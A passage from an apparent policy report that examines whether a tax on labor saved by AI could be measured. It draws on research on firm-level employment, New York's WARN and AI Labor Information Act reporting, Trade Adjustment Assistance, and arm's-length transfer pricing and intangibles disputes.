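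### From an average to one firm's bill

Suppose all these studies agreed that adopters employ 11 percent fewer people than they would have without AI. Applied to the insurer's 70 clerks, that average implies a baseline of about 79 clerks and a tax of about $66,000. If the insurer would have kept all 100 clerks, that tax is less than a third of what it should owe. Another firm might owe the same amount even though it saved no labor.

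Researchers can estimate an average effect precisely and still know little about the effect on any one worker. In the Danish data, the changes in earnings among similar workers had a standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, of about 30 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard could still rule out average effects above 2 percent because they had thousands of workers, whose good and bad luck mostly canceled out. An estimate for a single worker would include all of that worker's luck.

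A study can estimate the average effect of AI adoption across firms much more precisely than the effect on any one firm. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to AI, firms' staffing changes over two years have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A study of 2,500 adopters could then estimate their average change to within about 0.8 points. For one insurer with an expected baseline of 100 clerks, the 95 percent range would be roughly 61 to 139. If the baseline were 61, the insurer would have saved no labor, and if it were 139, the insurer would owe about $528,000. Studying another 2,500 firms would make the estimate of the average more precise but would barely narrow the range for this insurer.

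Averages also hide differences between kinds of firms. Bonin and colleagues found that the whole 11 percent gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. The insurer had 100 clerks before it bought the AI, which puts it just outside that group, so the estimate for firms of its size would be about zero.

An assessor could investigate the firm itself instead of relying on averages. The closest recent example is METR's 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team saw internal performance and staffing data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

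METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied research speed rather than staffing, but it also had to establish what one company would have done without AI. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A tax authority could demand such records and keep them confidential, but that would not remove the uncertainty, because METR had seen the redacted evidence and much of it still had more than one plausible interpretation.

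### Jobs lost at other firms

Automation may eliminate jobs at firms other than the one that automates. Two studies of industrial robots found this before the current wave of AI. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge studied 55,390 French manufacturers, 598 of which adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters took on more workers, but their competitors shrank, and employment fell overall in industries with more adoption. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka's *Robots and Firms* (2021), which covers Spain from 1990 to 2016, found that adopters increased employment by about 10 percent on average, while firms without robots lost a substantial number of jobs.

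An insurer that uses AI to cut its premiums might win enough customers to grow from 100 clerks to 110, while a rival without AI loses those customers and shrinks from 100 clerks to 75. Together they would employ 15 fewer people. Yet neither would owe a tax that measures saved labor against last year's headcount, because the first insurer has added clerks and the rival hasn't automated anything.

This also distorts the estimates. With the rival as the comparison, a difference-in-differences estimate would be that AI created 35 jobs at the first insurer. The method measures only how adopters did relative to non-adopters, so it misses any effect on the non-adopters. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem.

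Humlum and Vestergaard think the effect on other firms was small in Denmark. They argue that adopters could hardly have affected those firms much if the adopters' own staffing and pay had not changed, and 99.5 percent of workers who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. Barwick and colleagues found that AI enlarged the market for the Chinese sellers rather than only shifting sales between them. The French and Spanish pattern may therefore not apply to AI everywhere. Where it does, a tax on each firm's own savings would miss most of the lost jobs, however well officials measured those savings.

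### The people a firm never hires

Much of the adjustment so far seems to involve people firms didn't hire. Bonin and colleagues found that the Danish adopters fell behind by hiring less, not by laying people off. The shortfall was 25 percent in occupations exposed to AI and 7 percent in others. Wages didn't respond.

Young workers may be the most affected, since they depend most on new openings. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) found that junior employment fell at US firms that adopted AI relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment kept rising. The junior decline again came from slower hiring. The study identified adopters from job advertisements, which may be a poor guide to which firms use AI.

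Other evidence is less clear. Early-career employment in several exposed occupations has fallen in both the United States and Denmark, but the Danish decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that those workplaces could explain at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. They suggest that the wider economy may be responsible, or that firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI they hadn't yet adopted. Kharazian reports that the number of entry-level staff at the heaviest US adopters grew by 12 percent.

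If automation reduces employment mainly by slowing hiring, a tax on recorded job losses, such as New York's A3719, would miss most of the labor saved, even before any firm froze hiring to avoid the tax. Recorded losses are the easiest to tax, but taxing the rest would require an estimate of how many people the insurer would have hired without automation.

### How accurate would an estimate have to be?

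A firm that appeals its assessment can hire its own economists, who could choose different comparison firms, weights or years. If a reasonable choice halves the bill, the tax authority will struggle to defend the original figure.

No official standard defines how much error is acceptable, but 10 percent of the bill seems generous to the tax authority. Under the headcount baseline, the insurer owes $229,500 for 30 jobs. Keeping the error to 10 percent requires estimating the baseline to within three clerks out of 100. A tax on net savings would require more precision, because an error of three clerks would change that bill by 17 percent.

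Published research reaches that precision only for averages. Humlum and Vestergaard's 2 percent is an average over thousands of workplaces. Even with 718 firms, Chen and Stratton could rule out only average falls in engineering jobs larger than 13.8 percent. An error of that size on 100 clerks would change the tax by about $106,000.

Supporters of the tax could test whether better methods would close the gap. They could take payroll records for several thousand firms from 2015 to 2019, before any firm had a modern chatbot, and use only the records up to 2017 to predict how many people each firm employed in 2019. They could use any comparison firms and statistical methods they liked. Comparing each prediction with the firm's actual headcount would show how far off it was.

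If most predictions were within 3 percent, a tax authority could defend individual assessments based on the same method, at least while enough firms without AI remained for comparison. If the typical error was 10 or 20 percent, a firm's bill would depend largely on luck. The larger error seems much more likely, because a firm with 100 employees can easily gain or lose more than three of them in two years for reasons that don't appear in payroll records.

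## Do employers and officials report reliably why jobs were lost?

A tax on recorded job losses, such as New York's A3719, works only if someone can say why each job was lost. Employers are the obvious people to ask, and New York already asks them. Under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, employers must notify the state 90 days before a mass layoff or plant closure. Since March 2025, the notice form has had a checkbox for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks it then selects the technology, such as AI or robots, from a second menu, according to Entrepreneur.

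In the first year, no employer ticked the box. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counts more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. Employers cited reasons such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). In December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reported no notices citing AI in the year after the change, and mentioned no later ones.

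### What companies tell investors

Some companies are much more forthcoming with their shareholders. National Law Review reports that the software company Oracle shrank from 162,000 to 141,000 employees in its last fiscal year. The company acknowledged in its annual filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that adopting AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce." The payments company Block went from about 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cut to AI in a shareholder letter.

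Neither statement would be enough to calculate a tax. Oracle reported the fall in headcount and the effect of AI separately, so AI could account for a few hundred of the 21,000 jobs or nearly all of them. Dorsey's letter is more explicit, but it doesn't show how many people Block would have employed without AI.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Giella reports that, by the firm's count, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts (21 percent of the total) in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The two counts probably overlap heavily and so are not independent evidence.

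In Gallup polling published in June 2026, only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason for their layoff. This is compatible with Challenger's 21 percent, which covers only announced cuts, mostly at large companies. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, most of them without any announcement. The 142,393 announced cuts attributed to AI over eleven months are less than 1 percent of all layoffs and dismissals at that rate.

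Some of the 162 New York employers probably left the box blank when they should have ticked it, but the blank boxes alone don't prove this. If automation contributed to layoffs at 1 percent of the employers that filed notices, there would be about a one in five chance that all 162 could honestly leave the box blank. If the share were 5 percent, the chance would be about one in 4,000. The true share is probably above 1 percent, because the checkbox covers any contribution from technology, while Gallup's figure covers only the main reason.

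### Why the answers differ

One explanation is that a company that ticks the box risks bad publicity for replacing people with machines and gets nothing in return. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' reluctance as an obstacle two months before the checkbox appeared. Investors, by contrast, may welcome the same news as a sign of efficiency.

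That points to a second explanation, which is that some companies use AI as an excuse. A firm that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell shareholders that it is modernizing. If so, the firm exaggerated in its shareholder letter, and the form it left blank is more accurate. Under both explanations, companies would talk about AI to investors but not to the state, so we can't use that difference to determine which is right.

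A third possibility is that most layoffs have several causes. Gallup noted that AI can make a broader restructuring possible without anyone calling the layoffs AI-driven. But mixed causes can't fully explain the blank forms, since an employer is supposed to tick the box even if technology was only one cause.

New York added the checkbox without amending its WARN Act, so employers may reasonably be unsure whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether to report it when it was only part of the cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

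Other states are adopting firmer rules, which may produce better answers. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in their layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. California's SB 951, which takes effect in July 2027, will require extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. It leaves the existing penalties in the state's WARN Act unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. If California employers also report almost nothing, unclear instructions will no longer be a good explanation for the lack of reports.

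A tax would give employers a stronger reason to leave the box blank. For the insurer with 30 fewer clerks, ticking it today brings only some bad publicity. If ticking it also triggered a charge equal to a year's payroll tax, the insurer would owe $229,500. Officials could use shareholder letters as evidence against companies that left the box blank, but probably for only a year or two before lawyers removed any mention of AI from the letters.

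### The AI Labor Information Act

New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act to require employers to report more than a checkbox can record. The act, which replaced Senator Hinchey's earlier tax proposal, passed the Senate 38 to 22 and the Assembly 105 to 35 (Whittaker 2026, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*).

The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), covers any business operating in the state that has more than 50 employees or is publicly traded. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026) page shows that the threshold was 100 employees in earlier versions. By March 1 each year, a covered business would have to estimate three numbers for the previous calendar year:

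- employees it displaced, or whose hours it cut, "due in full or in part" to AI
- employees it hired, or whose hours it increased, for the same reason
- previously filled positions that it decided not to fill again because of AI, again in full or in part

The employer would also have to describe why it uses AI, how often it does so, and how people oversee the AI. The labor department would publish only combined figures, broken down by industry, region and business size.

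The third estimate improves on A3719 because it would capture jobs that disappear when people retire or resign. But it covers only positions someone once held, so the report would not include the 20 additional clerks the insurer might have hired.

A business that fails to report would face a penalty of up to $500 a day, which the department must reduce or waive if the business fixes the problem within 90 days of being notified. The bill doesn't say how to make the estimate and sets no separate penalty for a bad one. To fine the insurer for reporting that AI had displaced five clerks when it had displaced 30, officials would have to show that the estimate was so poor that it didn't count as a report.

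Critics focus on this weakness. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* calls separating the effects of AI from those of restructuring and market shifts "statistically speculative and operationally impossible." David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation told National Law Review that, outside clear cases such as chatbots that replace support agents, most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, warned that without a standard method the combined figures could mislead lawmakers. He would rather the state work with AI companies to learn how people use their products.

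Senator George Borrello told the Senate he wasn't sure whether a business that uses ChatGPT for its advertising instead of hiring someone would count. Under the bill's final text it probably wouldn't, unless the business previously employed someone in that position. Borrello also suggested that the labor department simply survey employers, but the bill is in effect a compulsory survey.

The Business Council complains that the state would punish firms for failing to report what they can't measure. This objection is weaker, because the law asks for estimates and a firm that makes a sincere attempt is unlikely to be fined. The Council's fear that competitors would learn trade secrets also seems exaggerated, because the public report would contain only aggregates. However, if a region has only one large employer in an industry, the aggregates could reveal that employer's information.

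The sponsors mostly defend the need for data. Hinchey told the Senate that nobody knows how many people AI will put out of work or how much unemployment support they will need. In the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the sponsors and several unions argue that a recurring dataset would show where to spend money on retraining. That is a good reason to collect rough figures. A retraining program can still work if the count of displaced clerks is off by 20 percent, especially if the errors are similar every year. But calculating an employer's tax bill requires more precision, and the sponsors haven't explained how employers would separate AI from other causes of job loss.

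It is unclear whether Governor Hochul has signed or vetoed the bill. It was still unsigned on August 27, 2026. NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026) reports that 388 of the 759 bills passed that year were awaiting a decision on November 4. Clark's *Full list* (2026) reports that Hochul signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 later that month. Giella's account of state laws on AI layoffs, published on December 3, does not mention the Act, which suggests it was not yet law. Hochul has until the end of the year to decide. If she signs the bill, the first reports will be due on March 1, 2027.

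Congress is considering a similar requirement in the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley that would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts it among six federal bills on AI and work introduced in the year to March 2026. The paper questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

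### When officials had to find the cause

Officials can investigate why jobs were lost instead of trusting employers' reports. The United States did this under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that gave retraining and extra income support to workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Congress created the program in 1962 and let it lapse in 2022, when the Labor Department stopped accepting new groups of workers.

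Three workers, a union, a state official or the employer could file a petition on behalf of everyone affected at a workplace. Under the Trade Act of 1974, investigators had to establish that a significant number of workers had lost their jobs or were about to, that the firm's sales or production had fallen, and that rising imports of competing products had "contributed importantly" to both. The act defined this as an important cause, but not necessarily the most important one. Workers could later also qualify if their employer had moved production abroad.

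Investigators asked the company for its sales, output, employment and imports, and surveyed its customers. Suppose a shirt factory's sales fell from $10 million to $7 million, and its largest customer had cut its orders by $2 million while buying $1.5 million more from abroad. That would be good evidence that imports contributed importantly, even if a recession had also hurt sales. Investigators didn't have to calculate how many of the factory's jobs would have survived without the imports, because certification covered the whole group of workers.

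The wording of the legal test greatly affected how many workers qualified. Under the original 1962 law, imports had to be "the major factor" in the job losses, and those imports had to result mainly from tariff cuts the United States had agreed to. No group of workers qualified until 1969. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and approvals became common.

The insurer's tax would depend on the wording in the same way. Suppose AI was the main reason that 12 of its 30 clerks lost their jobs, an important but secondary reason for 10, and a minor reason for the other 8.

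| Causal test | Clerks who count | One year's payroll tax |
|---|---|---|
| AI was the major factor | 12 | $91,800 |
| AI contributed importantly | 22 | $168,300 |
| AI contributed in full or in part | 30 | $229,500 |

The phrase "due to" in A3719 could mean any of the three. A legislature could define it, but officials would still have to sort the clerks into the right groups.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2007 that the Labor Department had approved about two thirds of petitions over the previous three fiscal years. The department most often denied petitions because the workers didn't make a physical product, which the law then required. The denial rate is therefore a poor measure of how often officials thought imports were not to blame.

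The courts found that investigators relied too heavily on employers. In 2006 the US Court of International Trade strongly criticized how the Labor Department had handled a petition from former employees of BMC Software. The department had rejected the petition after largely taking the company's word that it made no physical product, and approved it only after the workers sued. The court treated the case as an extreme example of a wider problem.

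Results also varied with the investigator. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman studied cases that the department had assigned to investigators more or less at random. Some investigators approved more cases than others, and Hyman used this variation to measure the benefits of retraining. Under a tax, such variation could leave two firms with similar layoffs owing very different amounts, depending on which officials handled their cases.

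Job losses from automation would in most respects be harder to investigate than those from trade. Imports appear in customs data and customers' purchasing records, so an investigator can check an employer's account against sources outside the firm. A fall in sales also helps confirm that foreign competition did some damage. The insurer's output rose while its staff shrank, and almost all the evidence about why is in its own files.

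The closest parallel is the rule for firms that moved production abroad, because investigators could ask who was now doing the work. They could ask the same about the claims that the 30 clerks used to process. If the AI system now handles those claims, its logs would be strong evidence that it took over the clerks' work. The logs would be much less useful if the remaining clerks had absorbed that work with some help from AI, or if the insurer had been planning to outsource it anyway.

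Under the trade program, the government paid for the benefits, so an employer lost nothing when its former workers qualified, and it could even file the petition for them. Under a displacement tax, the employer would pay for every worker officials counted as displaced by automation, so it would have good reason to dispute why the jobs were lost.

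## How arm's-length pricing works and whether it fits saved labor

Supporters of an imputed wage can point out that tax authorities already set prices for deals that no market has priced. Companies under common ownership often trade with each other and can choose almost any price.

Suppose that, instead of buying AI, the insurer had set up a tax-haven subsidiary whose clerks handle 100,000 of its claims a year. An unrelated firm would charge $12 a claim. If the subsidiary charges $20, the insurer's US profit is $800,000 lower and its US tax $168,000 lower, although the two companies' combined pre-tax profit is the same.

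The usual remedy is the arm's-length standard, and the OECD's *Transfer Pricing Guidelines* (2022) explain how to apply it. In the United States, section 482 of the tax code lets officials correct the prices. The main regulation, eCFR's *§ 1.482-1 Allocation of income and deductions among taxpayers*, requires results consistent with what unrelated companies would have achieved in the same transaction under the same circumstances. Identical transactions are rare, so officials usually look for comparable ones.

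### From a contract to a price

To check the subsidiary's price, an official must first establish what the deal is. The official starts with the contract but gives more weight to what the companies actually do. If the contract makes the subsidiary liable for mistaken payouts but the insurer covers every one, the official treats the insurer as bearing that risk.

The official then analyzes what each company does, which assets it uses and which risks it bears. A subsidiary that only checks forms should earn less than one that wrote the claims software and pays for its own mistakes.

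The official next looks for comparables, which are real transactions between unrelated parties. The best one may involve the subsidiary itself, if it also handles claims for unrelated insurers. Otherwise the official looks for independent firms that do similar work under similar contracts and market conditions. Where a difference affects the price, the official adjusts for it if the data allow. In an eCFR example, a manufacturer gives unrelated buyers a 2 percent discount on orders of 20 units and 5 percent on orders of 100. For a related company that orders 60 at a time, 3.5 percent is a reasonable estimate. For one that orders 1,000, the official needs an economic or statistical analysis, because the discount may not keep rising at the same rate.

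### The five methods

The OECD recognizes five methods, and the US rules have close equivalents. The table applies each to the subsidiary's 100,000 claims, with invented figures.

| Method | What the official compares | Example | Arm's-length charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable uncontrolled price | The price itself | Unrelated firms charge $12 a claim | $1,200,000 |
| Resale price | A reseller's gross margin | The insurer resells the service at $15 a claim, and similar resellers keep 20% | $1,200,000 |
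| Cost plus | The supplier's markup on its production costs | Handling a claim costs $10, and similar firms add 15% | $1,150,000 |
| Transactional net margin | Net profit relative to costs, sales or assets | With overheads, a claim costs $11, and similar firms earn 8% on all their costs | $1,188,000 |
| Profit split | Each company's contribution to a joint profit | The subsidiary has costs of $1.1 million and contributed 40% of a $500,000 joint profit | $1,300,000 |

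The OECD prefers the direct price comparison when it is as reliable as the alternatives. The US rules do not rank the methods and require whichever is most reliable in each case.

The Internal Revenue Service's *§ 1.482–9* (2025), which covers services, illustrates the first method with a consulting company that charges unrelated firms $400 an hour for project managers and $300 for technical staff. The company also provides a foreign subsidiary with 75 hours of project managers' time and 380 hours of technical staff's time. At the same rates, the arm's-length charge is $30,000 plus $114,000, or $144,000.

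The example also has a cost-plus version, reproduced by the reference site TPGuidelines, which likewise starts from the hours people worked. The company charges unrelated firms four times what its staff cost, which is $100 an hour for managers and $75 for technical staff. The same job then costs $36,000 in pay, and the charge is again $144,000.

Comparables seldom have exactly the same price. In another example in the eCFR, four have prices of $42, $44, $45 and $47.50. If the official can't be confident of having adjusted for every important difference, the acceptable range is roughly the middle half of the results, here $43 to $46.25. A company whose price falls inside the range owes nothing more. If the price falls outside, the official ordinarily moves it to the median, $44.50. The OECD acknowledges that transfer pricing is "not an exact science."

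### Pricing the work of the missing clerks

The insurer in the running example bought its AI from an unrelated vendor, so the $600,000 it paid is already an arm's-length price for the AI's work, and there is nothing for transfer pricing rules to correct. Calculating a savings tax requires the price of something the insurer didn't buy, the labor of more clerks.

Suppose each clerk used to handle 5,000 claims a year, at a wage cost of $10 a claim. The insurer now has 70 clerks and handles 600,000 claims a year. At the old pace, those clerks would have handled 350,000. The old-productivity baseline therefore attributes the other 250,000 claims, the work of 50 clerks, to the AI.

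The most direct way to price that work is to use an outsourcing firm's fee. If the firm charges $12 a claim and spends $9 of it on its own clerks' wages, the insurer's imputed wages are $2.25 million, and payroll tax on them is $344,250. (Taxing the whole fee would bring in $459,000, but part of that would be tax on the outsourcing firm's rent and profit.)

This estimate is reasonable as long as outsourcing firms employ people. Once they adopt AI too, competition will push their fees toward the cost of the software, which is $2.40 a claim for the insurer. If the market fee falls to $3 and almost none of it goes to wages, the imputed wage nearly disappears, but the government is still missing the payroll tax on the clerks' wages. The method would be working as designed, because $3 would be the arm's-length price of handling a claim.

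When close comparables don't exist, officials could use transactions from other countries or industries, which the OECD accepts with adjustments. That would help for a few years if AI spreads unevenly. Officials could also keep using fees from before AI, but the OECD expects data from the same period to be the most reliable, since older prices reflect older market conditions.

Cost plus has a more basic problem, because it starts from the supplier's costs and the supplier here is the AI vendor. Applied strictly, it gives a price for the AI service, which the insurer's invoice already shows. To value the saved labor, an official would have to replace the vendor's costs with the wages of 50 hypothetical clerks. At $50,000 each plus a 10 percent margin, their work would be worth $2.75 million, but payroll tax would apply only to the $2.5 million in wages.

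The $50,000 wage also goes out of date. If insurers everywhere need fewer clerks, the insurer may be able to hire new ones for $40,000. The 70 who stayed may earn $60,000, because the AI handles the easy claims and they handle the disputed ones. Payroll tax on the same 50 jobs is $306,000 at the lower wage and $459,000 at the higher one. Neither wage is clearly what the insurer would have paid without AI, because AI affected both.

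A net margin method compares the insurer's profit with that of similar insurers that haven't automated, so it doesn't use wages. Leaving aside payouts and other costs, the insurer has revenue of $7 million. After it automated, its profit rose from $2 million to $2.9 million, and its margin from 29 to 41 percent. If four similar insurers without AI have margins of 20, 26, 31 and 37 percent, the median is 28.5 percent. At that margin the insurer would have made about $2 million, so the method attributes about $905,000 to automation, almost exactly the $900,000 the insurer gained.

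That accuracy is partly luck. The middle half of the margins runs from 23 to 34 percent, so the estimated gain could be anywhere from $520,000 to $1.29 million. The method also measures extra profit rather than saved wages. If the insurer passed its whole $900,000 gain on to customers, its margin would be 33 percent, which is inside the range, and it would owe no tax despite employing 30 fewer clerks.

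Arm's-length pricing and a tax on saved labor also treat efficiency differently. In one of the OECD's examples, a company makes toasters more efficiently than the independent firm officials compare it with, and the OECD concludes that its profit should be higher. Officials are supposed to leave that extra profit with the company. A tax on saved labor would instead tax one kind of efficiency.

The other two methods are a poor fit. The resale price method requires a customer who buys claims handling separately, but the insurer sells policies. A profit split would have to divide $2.9 million between the clerks and the AI, which is the division Kovacev warned about. The AI's share would be about $424,000 if divided by cost, because the AI accounts for $0.6 million of the $4.1 million spent on the two, and about $1.2 million if divided by number of claims. When two companies have each contributed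 something valuable, officials can look for the split they would have negotiated. Here the insurer negotiated only with the vendor, which agreed to $600,000.

Every method also assumes that the AI and the clerks provide much the same service, but the AI may settle a claim in five minutes instead of ten days, or make mistakes that a clerk would have caught. Officials could adjust for such differences. However, the OECD warns that if many large adjustments are needed, the transactions may not be comparable, and that sophisticated adjustments can make a result look more scientific than it is.

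Volume is even harder to determine, because the insurer would never have paid $12 a claim for some of the AI's work, such as rereading old claims. In transfer pricing, the OECD assumes that an independent company compares a deal with its other realistic options. Officials could apply the same idea to exclude work that the insurer would not have bought at the human price, but they would first have to decide how much work it would have bought.

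### A price without a quantity

The main difference between the two tasks is that under a savings tax, officials also have to estimate how much labor the insurer would have hired without automation. In an ordinary transfer pricing case, they only have to price a transaction that took place. The tax-haven subsidiary's records, for example, show that it handled 100,000 claims.

The next table shows how much each uncertainty matters. It assumes that officials and the insurer have narrowed the wage cost of a claim to between $8.50 and $9.50, but haven't agreed on a baseline.

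| Baseline | Jobs saved | Claims those clerks would have handled | Payroll tax at $8.50 a claim | Payroll tax at $9.50 a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned outsourcing | 15 | 75,000 | $97,500 | $109,000 |
| Last year's headcount | 30 | 150,000 | $195,100 | $218,000 |
| Old productivity | 50 | 250,000 | $325,100 | $363,400 |

The disagreement about price changes the bill by about 12 percent, and the disagreement about quantity more than triples it. Comparables can narrow the disagreement about price but help much less with quantity, because another firm's invoices don't show how many clerks this insurer would have kept.

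### How far the precedent goes

Supporters can reply that transfer pricing also involves hypotheticals. Officials sometimes price dealings that the companies never recorded. In one OECD example, a parent company pays an outside firm for services that its subsidiaries receive, and the subsidiaries pay nothing. Officials infer from these facts what the parent provided to its subsidiaries and on what terms. US officials can also impute a contract based on how related companies behave.

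In exceptional cases, officials can disregard a deal that took place. The OECD describes a company in a flood-prone area with no active insurance market. It pays a related insurer an annual premium equal to 80 percent of the value of the property and stock covered. No sensible independent company would do that, so officials treat the insurance as if the company had never bought it. In another example, a company accepts a lump sum from a related company for the rights to everything it may invent over the next 20 years. Officials may treat the payment as financing, or as a fee for research.

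These powers don't cover saved labor. Officials can replace a deal only if it lacks commercial logic, and the replacement has to stay as close to the facts as possible. Paying $600,000 for software that saves $1.5 million in wages clearly makes commercial sense, so these rules would not let officials treat the insurer as if it had hired 30 clerks instead.

The OECD's chapter on business restructurings covers downsizing and closures, so it looks more promising, but it deals with cross-border changes in the relations between related companies. Suppose the 30 clerks had worked for a foreign subsidiary, and the insurer ended the arrangement and gave their work to its own AI. Officials would consider whether an independent contractor in the subsidiary's position would have received compensation. If the subsidiary had earned a 10 percent markup on $1.5 million of wages, it would lose $150,000 a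 year in profit. The wages would not be part of the loss, because the subsidiary would no longer pay them.

The closest precedent is location savings, the costs a corporate group saves by operating somewhere cheaper. Suppose a US clothing company has a subsidiary abroad that pays $2 million in wages to sew its shirts, and the same work would cost $5 million in the United States. To divide the saving between the two companies, tax officials may have to establish its size ($3 million here), how much of it customers or suppliers received, and how unrelated companies would have shared the rest. The $5 million is a counterfactual labor cost, and even the quantity of labor behind it is partly hypothetical, since an American factory might use more machines and fewer people.

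However, officials can often avoid this estimate. If they find independent factories in the same country, the OECD would have them use those factories' results, with no separate adjustment for the saving. In a similar example in the eCFR, a subsidiary that sews clothes at low cost can't justify a higher profit just because of that low cost, since competing factories could do the same work for the same amount. Where officials do estimate the saving, they use it to divide a profit that the group has earned, whereas a savings tax would apply to the estimate itself.

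Estimated hours can also help support an arm's-length price. The Internal Revenue Service gives the example of an insurance company whose subsidiary prices risk analysis with a computer program. The program's inputs include the estimated staff hours for a project. Officials may accept its results as indirect evidence of an arm's-length price if, among other conditions, the subsidiary prices work for unrelated customers in the same way. Those customers can refuse to pay, which gives the estimate a market test. An estimate of the hours an insurer's clerks would have worked without automation has no such test, because no one buys or sells those hours.

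Using transfer pricing's range rule in a savings tax would sacrifice much of the revenue, though supporters might still argue that governments that tolerate ranges in transfer pricing can tolerate them here too. With the earlier example's standard deviation of 20 percentage points and expected baseline of 100 clerks, the middle half of the plausible baselines runs from about 87 to 113. A company inside the range owes no adjustment, so the insurer would report 87 and pay tax on 17 jobs instead of 30, or $130,050 instead of $229,500. An insurer that had used AI to go from 100 clerks to 90 could report a baseline of 90 and pay nothing.

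## What disputes over intangibles show about taxing estimated values

Transfer pricing is hardest for intangibles, assets without physical form such as patents, software and brands. Each is more or less unique, so officials seldom find a comparable sale and have to estimate the price. The resulting disputes are the closest test of how well a government can tax an amount that no market has set.

### Pricing a buy-in

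Several of the largest disputes are about cost sharing. A US company and its foreign affiliate agree to split the cost of developing future technology, and the affiliate gets the rights to it abroad. The future technology builds on technology the US company already has, so the affiliate must also pay for that. This payment, the buy-in, is taxable income in the United States. A low buy-in leaves more profit with the affiliate, which usually pays less tax.

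A common way to estimate the buy-in is to forecast the profit that the existing technology will earn abroad and convert it to today's value:

**buy-in = sum, over each year of useful life, of forecast profit ÷ (1 + discount rate)^(years from now)**

The discount rate is the annual return that investors would require for taking the risk. Suppose the insurer's AI vendor lets an Irish affiliate sell its claims software in Europe, and the software will earn a profit of $10 million there in the first year. The vendor expects that profit to grow 5 percent a year for seven years and uses a discount rate of 18 percent.

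| Assumptions | Buy-in |
|---|---|
| 5% growth, seven years, 18% discount rate | $42.9 million |
| Growth of 10% | $48.5 million |
| Discount rate of 14% | $48.6 million |
| Useful life of four years | $28.7 million |
| Unlimited useful life | $76.9 million |
| Unlimited useful life and a 14% discount rate | $111.1 million |

The highest price is almost four times the lowest, and at a 21 percent rate the US tax ranges from $6 million to $23 million. The assumed useful life affects the price most. The vendor could argue that its engineers will replace today's code within four years, and the tax authority could reply that every later version will be based on it.

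### Four cases before Facebook

Companies and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) have taken several such disputes to the US Tax Court. In the table, the Veritas, Amazon and Facebook figures are values of the transferred technology, while the other two are changes in tax or taxable income.

| Company | Tax years | Company's figure | IRS figure | Court's result | Years from first tax year to first ruling |
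|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas | 1999–2001 | $166 million | $1.675 billion at trial | Company's method, with corrections | 10 |
| Amazon | 2005–2006 | About $255 million | About $3.5 billion at trial | Company's method, with corrections | 12 |
| Medtronic | 2005–2006 | No extra tax | About $1.36 billion in extra tax | About $14 million at first, later overturned | 11 |
| Coca-Cola | 2007–2009 | No extra income | More than $9 billion in extra income | Mostly the IRS's figure | 13 |
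| Facebook | 2010 | $6.3 billion | $19.9 billion | About $7.8 billion | 15 |

Veritas made data storage software. Its Irish affiliate paid $166 million for existing technology, according to the U.S. Tax Court's *Veritas Software Corp. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (2009). The IRS at first wanted to add $2.376 billion to the company's income for 2000, according to the company's petition in Tax Notes' *Software Company Seeks Redetermination of Deficiencies and Penalties*.

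The IRS's expert assumed that the existing software would keep earning money indefinitely. Judge Foley instead started from royalties that computer makers had paid Veritas, gave the software an average useful life of four years, and raised the discount rate from 13.7 to 20.47 percent. The court called the IRS's figure "arbitrary, capricious and unreasonable," as the Journal of Accountancy reported.

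The opinion gave no corrected total. In *US Transfer Pricing Developments*, the law firm Miller & Chevalier thought the corrected total would be much closer to the company's figure. Symantec, which had bought Veritas, expected to pay no additional cash. The IRS did not appeal, but in its *Action on Decision* (2010) it rejected both the result and the reasoning.

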